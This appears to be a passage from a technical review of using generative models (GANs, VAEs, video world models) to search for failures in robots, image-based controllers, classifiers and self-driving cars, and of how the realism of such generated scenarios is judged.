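In one run, random draws from the GAN's latent distribution, with the same repair, filled 563 cells of the archive, and CMA-ME filled 624. The difference was statistically significant over five runs of each. The 11% gain is modest, but the additional kitchens found by the adaptive search included narrow corridors with dead ends. The GAN could generate these layouts, but random draws seldom produced them.

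The comparison with raw inputs is weaker. Fontaine and colleagues ran a second search that replaced 20 random tiles at a time and then applied the repair. They judged the result by eye from two example kitchens, which had empty rooms and little symmetry. This search used a simpler algorithm, because CMA-ME works only on continuous numbers. The experiment therefore suggests that the GAN keeps kitchens similar to those people design, but not that it makes failures easier to find. Real kitchens can have empty rooms too, so some layouts that the GAN avoids are possible.

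In the user study, 27 people each played online in 12 of the generated kitchens, using a keyboard and working with a simulated robot. Kitchens that had produced an uneven division of work in simulation also did so with people on two of the three measures. Both players were active for a larger share of the time in kitchens chosen for smooth teamwork. But the time players spent stuck did not differ significantly between kitchens chosen for good teamwork and those chosen for poor teamwork, because people quickly gave way to the robot.

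Time stuck is the closest of these measures to an outright failure, and an earlier check had made it look dependable. The researchers had made the simulated person act at random 5% of the time and compared how the kitchens ranked on each measure with and without the random actions. Time stuck had the highest rank correlation, 0.85. So adding noise to a model of a person is a poor substitute for testing with people, since it keeps the model's basic behavior, which here included not stepping aside.

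### Scenarios with few numbers

Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, searched for failures of a robot arm that works alongside a person. They mention a generative model's latent vector as one possible description of a scenario, but their experiments use raw inputs, which are so few that a generative model would have little to compress. In one task, the robot helps a person steer the arm with a joystick, and nine numbers give the positions of two objects and the person's path. In the other, the person and the robot share a workspace, and six numbers give the positions of three objects.

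The method also saves simulator time by using a neural network to predict where the person and the robot will move and, from that, how long the task will take. An archive search uses these predictions to pick scenarios, the simulator runs them, and the network is retrained on the results. If the search exploits an error in the network, the simulator reveals it and the next round of training corrects it.

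With 10,000 simulator runs each, two versions of this method beat random search and a more advanced archive search in all three experimental settings, and beat MAP-Elites, a simpler archive search, in two of them. The version that follows the network's gradients did better than the other version on the nine-number task, worse in one of the six-number settings and about the same in the other. The network saved time overall when a simulated run took a couple of minutes, but not when it took only seconds.

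This system also repairs invalid scenarios with an integer program. The repair moved objects that lay outside the workspace to the nearest edge, so the score did not favor returning to the interior, and the search could drift ever farther out. Bhatt and colleagues corrected this by subtracting the size of the repair from the score. A latent search with a repair step could drift in the same way, because many distant latent vectors may be repaired to the same layout.

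The researchers recreated four failures with a real arm while a person copied the simulated person's movements. In one, the robot set off towards an object, inferred that the person wanted it too, and had to go all the way back to another. The demonstrations show that the failures can happen if a person moves that way. It is unknown how often people do, and Bhatt and colleagues left out a user study partly because observing such rare failures would require a very large number of participants. The search also exposed errors in the simulator, including object positions that the real arm could reach but the simulated one couldn't.

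### A proof about generated images

A controller that steers from camera images is harder to test, because nobody can list the images it might receive. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway using greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about $3.4\times10^{38}$ images, and most would look nothing like a runway.

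Katz and colleagues trained a GAN whose generator $G$ takes the aircraft's state $s$ and two latent numbers $z$ and returns an image. The state is the aircraft's distance from the centreline, $p$, and its heading error, $\theta$. The latent numbers are meant to capture variation along the runway, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Joining the generator to the controller gives one network that maps these four numbers to a steering angle $\phi$.

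The proof divides the possible states into 16,384 cells. For each cell $c$, a verification program bounds the smallest and largest steering angles,

$$\phi_{\min}(c)=\min_{s\in c,\;z\in Z}\phi\big(G(z,s)\big),\qquad \phi_{\max}(c)=\max_{s\in c,\;z\in Z}\phi\big(G(z,s)\big),$$

where $Z$ is the allowed range of latent values. A simple model of the aircraft's motion turns this range into a list of cells that the aircraft could reach next. Working backwards from the runway's edges, the program marks a cell as possibly unsafe if any of its next cells is. From every remaining cell, the aircraft is guaranteed to stay on the runway. These cells include every position on the runway, provided that the heading error is fairly small. When the heading error starts below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

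This guarantee is stronger than any search result because it covers every latent vector in $Z$, including improbable ones. But the minimum and maximum are taken only over images that $G$ can generate. For a given state, varying the two latent numbers produces at most a two-dimensional surface in the 128-dimensional image space, so almost every real image lies off that surface. The program never evaluates the controller on an image with a new skid mark or a wet runway, so the guarantee does not cover such images.

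A poor generator can even make the proof easier. If it produces less varied images, the smallest and largest steering angles move closer together and more cells pass. Katz and colleagues trained one generator that showed only the gaps between the centreline dashes, a GAN failure known as mode collapse. A proof based on it would not have covered images that contain a dash.

They caught the problem with a measure of recall. For each training image $o_i$, taken in state $s_i$, they computed the distance to the nearest image that the generator could make,

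$$d_i=\min_{z\in Z}\|o_i-G(z,s_i)\|,$$

and counted the share of images with $d_i$ below a chosen limit. Changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. The generator that they used for the proof came closer to the training images than the collapsed one did, and its worst match was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line.

Recall is useful for choosing between generators, but the guarantee still has a gap because the controller's output on a real image can differ from its output on the nearest generated one, and the proof leaves no margin for this. Katz and colleagues propose adding pixel noise to the verification in later work. The recall figures also come from the 10,000 training images, which a flight simulator rendered along a single 200-metre stretch of runway, so they provide no evidence about a real camera. The researchers limited the latent numbers to between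 −0.8 and 0.8 because the generator produced flawed images near the edges of the original range of −1 to 1. This removed 36% of the latent square but hardly changed recall.

Three years later, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still described this kind of generator as the state of the art and reported that no established method could model the full range of images a system might encounter.

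### Misread digits and traffic signs

In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025) train a conditional VAE on labelled images, follow gradients in its latent space to find images that a classifier gets wrong, and group these failures by their latent vectors. Each group points to a possible weakness for engineers to examine.

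The method produced failures for every class in two public data sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). It found up to 75 times as many failures as random sampling from the same latent space. This comparison measures the benefit of using gradients, not of searching latent coordinates instead of pixels. The researchers also planted faults in a classifier and used the method to detect them.

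A conditional decoder should return an image of the requested class, but the search favours images that are hard to read. If the search turns a 50 speed limit sign into something between a 50 and a 60, the classifier's answer may be no worse than a person's, so judging such failures requires human raters. A misread image also doesn't necessarily cause a driving failure, since a car's camera captures a sign in many frames and the car may have a map.

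### Video models as simulators

In the drone tests, the decoder proposes an obstacle course and a separate physics simulator determines whether the drone hits something. A *video world model* produces both the scene and the outcome. It generates the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions, so it determines whether a gripper drops a cup. Bias in the learned prior can therefore change a test's outcome as well as the choice of scenarios.

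*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot with four cameras. In the generated video, eight versions of a learned policy attempted five tasks in closed loop for eight seconds at a time, from 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People scored the videos, and the researchers ran the same tests on real robots. The study included more than 1,600 real trials, counting further tests on altered scenes.

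The video model ranked the eight policies accurately, although the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones. To test unfamiliar conditions, the researchers used an image editor to add toys, change the background or replace the object to be moved, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that new objects would be the hardest change, and its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.86.

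The researchers also used edited scenes to look for unsafe behaviour. A language model helped select scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand next to the block. It also closed a laptop on request with a pair of scissors still inside. The robot repeated both behaviours when the researchers recreated the scenes with props. The researchers produced the edited scenes with text instructions and an image editor, and did not use an optimiser to search the video model's latent inputs. They report that the video model still has difficulty with small objects and contact, and sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere.

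### Matching success rates without matching failures

Studies of this kind usually report the correlation between predicted and real success rates. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a second measure, rank violation, which penalises a model for ranking two policies in the wrong order and weights the error by the gap in their real performance. A model can score perfectly on both measures and still miss many failures. Suppose three policies succeed in 20%, 40% and 60% of real trials, and the model predicts 60%, 70% and 80%. The correlation is 1 and the ranking is correct, but the model predicts only half as many failures as really occur for each policy.

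Video world models can make tasks look easier than they are. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) did so, though the study had only five real runs for each task and policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that ordinary world models often show a completed task after a failed grasp. A line fitted to their predictions gives a success rate of 8.7% for a policy that never succeeds. Additional training cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator.

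*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) trains its model on failures as well as successes. It reports a correlation of 0.983 between success rates estimated with the model and real success rates, across six policies and 540 evaluations. But the model received each policy's whole sequence of actions in advance, so the policy could not react to the generated video. An action sequence can also reveal the outcome, for example when a robot reaches for the same object twice.

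Agreement also depends on which policies a study compares. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that its model preserved the ranking of policies, although realistic contact with objects remained difficult. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) used the same test and found that some world models reversed the real order of two policies when the sampler took only two steps. A survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the model.

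Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the failures themselves in *WorldFailBench*. They ran policies in seven world models, in two conventional simulators and, for two tasks, on a real humanoid robot, and labelled each failure by type and by the stage of the task at which it happened. A planning failure means the robot chose the wrong target or order of steps, and an execution failure means it chose correctly but, for example, dropped the object. On the two-armed tasks in RoboTwin, one of the simulators, the models' frequencies for these types were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. None of the seven models, including the one that tracked success rates best, reliably reproduced how policies differed in the stages at which they failed.

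Their third test matters most for failure search. They took pairs of nearby scenes, such as a basket in two slightly different positions, where a policy's success rate in the simulator drops sharply from one scene to the other. In 95.2% of the responses on RoboTwin, the world models understated the size of the change. A search follows such changes towards a failure, so it has little to follow when a model flattens them. The test is strict, because a model that places the drop a few centimetres farther along also counts as missing it. But that error would also mislead an engineer who used the model to decide where to put the basket.

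### Searching the noise of a video model

*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches over the starting noise of a video world model, which none of the diffusion and flow systems for traffic did. It keeps the robot's actions fixed and looks for a future in which they end badly. For instance, if a robot drops an open bag from high above a table, the contents may or may not spill.

The tester describes the bad outcome in words. A vision-language model then judges whether the generated video $o$ shows it, and the search raises

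$$\log p(\text{yes}\mid o)-\log p(\text{no}\mid o).$$

The noise has about a million numbers in the driving model and 50,000 in the robot-arm model. Passing gradients back through every denoising step would take too much memory, so Seo and colleagues compute the gradient at the finished video, rescale it, and apply it directly to the noise.

StressDream penalises noise whose length differs from that of a typical random draw, which is about 1,000 for noise with a million numbers. A penalty on low prior density would instead pull the noise towards the centre of the prior, which is untypical of random draws. Noise of the right length can still have a structure that random noise lacks, so two more terms penalise correlations between the numbers and uneven patterns across the image.

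Seo and colleagues tested whether the method predicts failures that cannot happen, using a simulated car whose steering reverses at random in a fifth of its steps. They knew the car's exact dynamics, and report that the search produced failures only where the car could fail. With existing driving and manipulation models, the share of harmful outcomes the method detected rose from 54% to 94%. Choosing actions that avoided the predicted failures raised a learned robot policy's success rate from 39% to 71%.

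Seo and colleagues count an outcome as plausible if the learned model supports it. The search therefore cannot find a spill that the model never generates, and it may find one that only a modelling error makes possible. The vision-language model can also misjudge videos, and an optimiser will tend to find the ones it misjudges. *Where World Models Break* (2026) describes a search for natural inputs that a world model predicts badly. A tester who ran such a search first would know which generated failures to distrust.

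A model trained on broad video may be able to generate hazards that are missing from a company's own recordings. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) presents a driving simulator built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Its examples include a tornado, an elephant and a truck facing the wrong way, in both camera and lidar data. Engineers create such scenes with text prompts, road layouts and driving inputs, and Waymo describes no automatic search for failures. Waymo also published no figures on how closely the generated drives match real ones, so it is unclear whether the elephant, for example, moves realistically.

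There is very little evidence on latent search against learned manipulation policies, and most of it comes from StressDream. Most other work on these policies changes the scene directly. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), for example, deforms objects until a robot can no longer grasp or insert them, and confirms some of the failures on real hardware. No published study appears to compare the same search in raw input space and latent space on a manipulation policy, as Humeniuk and Khomh did for drones and lane-keeping cars.

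## Realism judged by scores, by people and against recorded crashes

StressDream counts a generated spill as plausible if its video model supports it, and one of STRIVE's realism results for its attackers comes from STRIVE's own learned prior. In both cases, the score meant to check the generator comes from the generator itself. Testers can rely less on the generator by using a second network, statistics of recorded driving, the judgement of people who watch the result, or records of real crashes.

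### Scores from the generator or its training data

A search that penalises improbable scenarios already favours a high density $q(x)$ under the generative model, so a high average of $\log q(x)$ mostly reflects how well the search met its own objective rather than how realistic the scenarios are. An attack on raw accelerations without that penalty will tend to score worse even if its drivers behave just as naturally. The average also favours a lack of variety, since a generator that always returned the single most likely scenario would outscore a sample of real traffic. Errors in the model distort the score too. If the model makes hard braking far too rare, as the Gaussian braking model described earlier does, a recording of a real emergency stop counts as unrealistic.

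A separate network removes the direct link between the search and the score, but if it learns from the same recordings, it has the same gaps. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured the effect with images. They ran five programs that generate pictures to fool an image classifier, then checked the pictures with software and with people. The two software checks, DAIV and SelfOracle, each train a VAE on the classifier's own training images and reject any picture that the VAE reconstructs badly. Two of 220 crowd workers looked at each picture and said what it showed, or that it showed nothing from the right category. The researchers counted only the pictures on which both workers agreed.

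DLFuzz makes small changes to pixels. DeepJanus redraws a digit as a set of curves and moves their control points. Sinvad searches a generative model's latent space by adding random noise to one coordinate at a time. Feature Perturbations changes the output of a generative model's first layers. The table gives results for photographs of house numbers and for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

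| Images | Program | Accepted by DAIV / SelfOracle | Valid according to people | Valid images that kept the intended label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | DLFuzz | 100% / 100% | 96% | 50% |
| | Sinvad | 100% / 100% | 90% | 9% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 99% / 100% | 81% | 46% |
| | DeepJanus | 0% / 1% | 61% | 9% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% / 100% | 100% | 95% |
| | Sinvad | 100% / 100% | 60% | 83% |
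| | Feature Perturbations | 100% / 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across all three image collections, which also included handwritten digits, people agreed on 369 pictures from the two programs that use a generative model, and judged 26 of them invalid. Neither software check rejected any of the 26. A check that accepted everything would have agreed with people on 93% of these pictures, so such checks can reach the high agreement rates reported for them without catching any bad tests. Riccio and Tonella explain that the VAEs had learned the small visual features that made up the invalid pictures, so they could reconstruct pictures that made no sense as a whole.

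Both checks also rejected all 46 of the DeepJanus house numbers that people could read, because the pictures were black and white and looked unlike the photographs in the training set. A tester who filtered scenarios with such a check would lose valid hazards because they were unfamiliar. A latent search can have the same bias from its learned prior.

Sinvad's house numbers were usually readable, but the label column shows that the search had often turned a 5 into another digit, so the classifier was right to call it something else. Multiplying 90% by 9% gives about one reported failure in twelve that was a real mistake by the classifier. Like unsolvable traffic scenarios, the altered digits don't show a fault in the system being tested.

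Some of these results rest on few pictures. Each program produced only 20 ImageNet pictures, all starting from the class "pizza". The two raters disagreed about half of Sinvad's, so its 60% means six of the ten they agreed on. The pattern on house numbers is based on about 75 pictures per program.

### Distances between distributions

Many driving studies compare the speeds, accelerations or jerks of generated vehicles with those of recorded ones. This can catch errors that a likelihood score misses, such as a car that trembles from side to side. Gong and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M=(P+Q)/2$:

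$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions is zero when they match and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 when they do not overlap. If hard braking makes up 1% of the recorded accelerations, and a model never brakes hard but reproduces all other accelerations in the right proportions, the divergence is only 0.0035. The generators that Gong and colleagues compare score between 0.101 and 0.151 on acceleration, so a model could lose all of its hard braking without changing its place in such a ranking.

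These distances also don't measure the order of events or the relation between vehicles. Suppose two cars cross at a junction two seconds apart. If a program replays the later car's recording two seconds early, the cars collide, and neither driver reacts. Every speed and acceleration is unchanged, so the divergence is exactly zero.

### People who watch generated traffic

Most people who watched that junction crash would notice that neither driver braked. Several recent studies have therefore asked people to rate generated traffic.

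*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) showed 40 videos of dangerous situations to 30 licensed drivers, who rated them on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.765 for plausibility and 4.934 for danger. If drivers could give only whole numbers, at least 76% of the plausibility ratings and at least 93% of the danger ratings were fives. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a better generator to score higher. They are also hard to interpret without ratings of real near misses on the same scale, because real near misses can look implausible too.

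In *TrafficAlign* (2026), six graduate students rated how likely 100 scenarios written by a language model were to occur in their settings, half in New York City and half in Yellowstone National Park. The average ratings were 4.553 and 4.627 out of 5. People can judge this for ordinary traffic but have little basis for judging rare hazards. A driver who spends 300 hours a year on the road passes through about 135,000 eight-second scenes. That driver would meet a hazard that occurs in one scene out of 100,000 about once a year, and one that occurs in one out of ten million about once in 74 years. A five-point scale is too coarse to show that difference, and most drivers have never met the rarer hazard.

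Raters also differ in their judgments. In *Text2Scenario* (2025), people rated 23 generated scenarios on how well they matched a written description and on whether the driving made sense. The raters agreed less about the driving, which the study attributes to differences in their driving experience. Experienced drivers expected road users to take account of one another, and some of the scripted road users did not.

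*From Particles to Perils* (2026) recruited 30 experienced drivers online, showed them 12 videos of safety violations, and asked them to rate only how realistic the surrounding vehicles' paths looked. This keeps an odd decision by the car under test from lowering the traffic's rating. Drivers who rated a video below neutral had to give a reason, which can help a tester identify the movement that looked wrong.

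Comparing generated behaviour with real recordings is a more demanding test than having people rate it. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers and pedestrians on 336 recorded close encounters, then continued their training in a driving simulator. This produced a data set of more than 198,000 encounters at intersections. In a Turing test, in which people try to tell generated behaviour from real behaviour, the researchers found the generated evasive movements indistinguishable from recorded ones.

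Such a result depends on how many judgements a study collects. If people could pick out the generated movement 55% of the time instead of 50%, a study would need about 780 judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test also covers only the encounters that the generator produces, so people judging whether a pedestrian's sidestep looks human couldn't notice if no pedestrian in 198,000 encounters ever tripped. Pu and colleagues selected their 336 encounters using a threshold on the time to collision, and did not withhold any kind of encounter to see whether the simulated agents would still produce it.

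These ratings are only indirect evidence about latent search, because most of the scenarios came from language models or from trained agents.

### Near misses found in driving logs

Gong and colleagues, at the self-driving company Waabi, compared generated traffic with recorded dangerous situations. They searched the company's driving logs for abrupt cut-ins, hard braking and similar events, found about 500 and set a fifth of them aside for testing. The training data also included about 10,000 ordinary recorded scenes and 10,000 simulated near misses.

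Training has two stages. A conditional VAE first learns from all the data, then the researchers freeze it and train a flow on the dangerous scenes alone. For each dangerous scene, they take a latent vector $Z_0$ from the VAE's prior, which receives only the past, and another, $Z_1$, from its encoder, which also receives the dangerous future. Flow matching trains a velocity field that leads from $Z_0$ to $Z_1$, just as CCFM trains one that leads from random noise to recorded driving.

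To generate a scene, the flow maps a sample from the prior to a dangerous latent vector, which the VAE's decoder turns into traffic. When the researchers trained both stages together, the VAE's latent space kept shifting while the flow was learning it, and training was often unstable.

The comparison uses the held-out real events. A near miss is a scene in which the time to collision with the vehicle ahead falls below three seconds. Lower values are better for path error, speed distance and acceleration distance.

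| Generator | Scenes with a near miss | Vehicles that collide | Path error | Speed distance | Acceleration distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE, all data | 22.9% | 0.7% | 5.71 | 0.245 | 0.101 |
| Plain VAE, dangerous scenes only | 31.2% | 0.8% | 7.32 | 0.278 | 0.136 |
| STRIVE with the same VAE | 30.2% | 7.0% | 7.22 | 0.277 | 0.151 |
| VAE with flow | 45.8% | 1.6% | 6.51 | 0.262 | 0.131 |

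The plain VAE trained on all the data has the lowest error on every realism measure in the table, even though the test events are all dangerous and it produces the fewest near misses. This is probably because most vehicles in a dangerous scene drive normally, so they dominate the averages. Because of this weakness of distribution distances, described above, the three columns on the right can't show whether the dangerous part of a scene is realistic. Training only on dangerous scenes made all of these measures worse, which Gong and colleagues attribute to losing useful information about background traffic.

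The near-miss results favour the flow. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 96 scenes, in which case the flow's lead over STRIVE would be 15 scenes, a little over two standard errors. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The reported numbers also conflict. For the plain VAE, the median of each scene's smallest time to collision was 2.9 seconds, so at least half of its scenes should have fallen below three seconds, yet its stated near-miss rate is 22.9%. Excluding scenes that end in a collision might explain part of the gap, but the plain VAE has few collisions.

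The flow may also have benefited in the test from information that STRIVE and the plain VAEs lacked. It receives a label for how severe the scene should be, which the researchers compute for the training scenes from vehicle motion and time to collision. Without the label, its near-miss rate was 31.9%, about the same as STRIVE's. When every scene was given the same label, its path error was between 8.3 and 9.7, depending on the label, compared with 6.51 in the main comparison. The lower error would make sense if each scene in the main comparison came with the label for its own recorded outcome.

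Mixing recorded and simulated dangerous events helped most when each had a substantial share. The near-miss rate was 45.8% with 20% real events and 58.3% with either 40% or 60%. Only about 400 real events are left for training, so a flow that uses only these is trained repeatedly on the same few situations. The simulator supplies thousands of scenes but only two manoeuvres.

At a share of 40%, training draws each real event about 17 times as often as each simulated one, assuming that all 10,000 simulated scenes are used. The model then learns its driving style from the real events, while the simulated ones add variety in the surroundings. The best share probably depends on the number of mined events, and a company with 50,000 of them might gain little from simulation. It also depends on how well the simulator imitates dangerous events. In one version of their simulated data, the researchers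 tuned the braking and time to collision to roughly match the real events.

Those real events still reflect what the researchers searched for. A search for hard braking will find a driver who brakes late for a cut-in, but it can miss a driver who drifts through a red light if nobody brakes. The test events came from the same search as the training events, so a generator can do well on them without producing any hazard that the search rules overlooked. The near-miss measure is also narrow because it considers only the vehicle ahead and not one approaching from the side.

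Gong and colleagues don't report the near-miss rate of the held-out events, so it's unclear whether 45.8% is too low or 58.3% too high. They also didn't withhold any kind of hazard from training. The closest they came was a flow trained only on simulated danger, which reached 39.5% on the real test events. But its simulated scenes included cut-ins and hard braking, two of the hazards they had searched the logs for, and its VAE had already learned from the real events. None of the held-out events was a collision, so this comparison doesn't show how realistic the generated crashes are.

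### Collisions assembled from ordinary traffic

*Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* uses synthetic crash data in its experiments. Its VAE is meant to learn what makes a situation dangerous from accident records, which would link its scenarios more closely to real crashes.

The researchers took drone recordings of German motorways and picked out cars that had just changed lanes. They paired each one with a car that had been close to the same spot at another time and placed the two together, as in the junction example. For intersections, they used a motion predictor to drive all the road users until some collided. Each method produced 7,000 dangerous states for each of three types of collision (front, left side and right side).

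The VAE compresses the seven numbers that describe an encounter to five, and this separates the three types well. When the researchers grouped the motorway states into three clusters without using the labels, clustering in latent space put 99% of the states in a cluster dominated by their own type, compared with 58% for the raw inputs. The latent coordinates clearly help a tester aim at a known type of collision, but they don't help discover a new one.

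In 1,000 simulated motorway runs per collision type, the method caused the requested left-side collision in 14.7% of runs and the requested right-side collision in 11.0%, compared with 1.2% and 0.7% for a baseline that always chose the most dangerous of the predictor's usual manoeuvres. The method caused requested front collisions less often than the baseline, in 0.6% of runs against 1.6%. At intersections, it caused all three types more often, with rates of 3.5% to 5.9% against 1.0% to 1.4%.

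To judge realism, the researchers compared the cars' relative positions at impact with those in the synthetic collisions. They conclude from the small differences that the method preserves "fidelity to real-world risky behaviors". The comparison can't support this, because the reference collisions are either pairs of cars that never met or the errors of a motion predictor. It shows that the method reaches the states on which its VAE was trained. The training data included all three requested types of collision, so the experiments don't test whether the method can produce a new type. The researchers plan to use realistic accident data in later work.

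### A roundabout with the right number of crashes

In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023), Yan, Zou and colleagues compared simulated crashes with real crash records. Their simulator, NeuralNDE, models a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where roadside sensors had recorded the paths of all vehicles and police reports listed the crashes from 2016 to 2020. In about 15,000 simulated hours, the vehicles crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout.

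A neural network learns from the recordings how all vehicles move together. Because it has hardly any crashes to learn from, it gets dangerous moments wrong and causes far too many collisions. A second network therefore moves vehicles apart whenever two are about to overlap. Yan and colleagues report that this correction reduces the error in the crash rate by several orders of magnitude. With a small probability, the simulator skips the correction and lets the crash happen.

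The researchers set this probability from the crash records. They begin with a single value $a$ for all crashes, run the simulator, and multiply $a$ by the ratio of the recorded crash rate to the simulated one. They repeat this until the two rates agree. Then they give each type of crash $j$ its own probability,

$$a_j=a\,\frac{s_j^{\text{recorded}}}{s_j^{\text{simulated}}},$$

where $s_j$ is the share of crashes that are of type $j$. If sideswipes make up half of the simulated crashes but a quarter of the recorded ones, the simulator lets them happen half as often as before.

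The match in crash rate and in the mix of crash types therefore comes from this calibration and doesn't test the learned model. The calibration can correct how often a type of crash happens, but if the network never proposes that type, its simulated share is zero for every value of $a_j$. Yan and colleagues didn't remove a crash type from the records to see what the simulator would do without it.

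The study's other comparisons are more informative because the researchers did not fit the simulator to them directly. The simulator reproduced crash severity, the distance between vehicles in near misses, and the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, though the severity result depends partly on getting the mix of crash types right. A second test at a German roundabout covered only ordinary driving. The researchers also warn that people may drive differently around an automated vehicle, in which case even a perfect copy of this roundabout would need changes before it could test one.

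### Attackers next to reconstructed crashes

STRIVE and LD-Scene generate crashes without using crash records, so comparing their output with such records is an independent test of both. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, using two American sources. The first is a set of crashes that other researchers reconstructed from SHRP2, a study that recorded people's everyday driving. The second is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's list of situations that lead to crashes, with their frequencies.

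Peng and colleagues divide a crash into four stages: a driver forms an intention, becomes aware of a risk, responds to the emergency, and then hits something. In the real crashes, vehicles slowed down more and more during the last four seconds. In the scenarios from STRIVE and LD-Scene, they mostly kept accelerating towards the car under test, with hardly any emergency response before impact.

This supports the concern that STRIVE's realism is weakest for the attacker in the seconds that decide the test. STRIVE's objective rewards an attacker for getting close but not for trying to avoid the crash, as a real driver usually would. A planner that handles a driver who brakes late may still fail against one who speeds up until impact, and that failure is a poor guide to how the planner will perform on the road. The comparison doesn't show how much of this behaviour comes from the latent space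 and how much from the objective. LD-Scene has a different generative model but also aims for collisions, which suggests that the objective is at least partly responsible.

The same study presents a new generator, CrashSim. A vision-language model uses an ordinary recorded scene and the crash statistics to pick a likely conflict. The system then retrieves a similar reconstructed crash from a small library and uses its timing and relative motion to guide a diffusion model trained on ordinary driving. CrashSim matched the real crashes more closely than STRIVE and LD-Scene in the braking before impact and in the mix of crash types.

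CrashSim's score is less independent than its rivals' scores because its library and statistics come from the same two sources it is compared against. When the researchers removed the retrieved crashes, the run-up to impact became less realistic. Removing the vision-language model made the mix of crash types less realistic. The match therefore comes largely from the records the system receives. The system can move a recorded crash pattern to a new road, and the researchers made more than 4,000 crashes and near misses this way. But the comparison doesn't test whether it can produce a pattern that its library lacks.

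Matching the mix of human crashes is also a questionable goal when testing an automated car. The recorded mix depends on how people fail, for example by following too closely while distracted. An automated car that never gets distracted but misjudges oncoming traffic would have a different mix of crashes, and a test set with the human proportions would contain too few of the situations where it fails. The behaviour of other road users needs to match the records, but the types of crash should depend on the policy under test.
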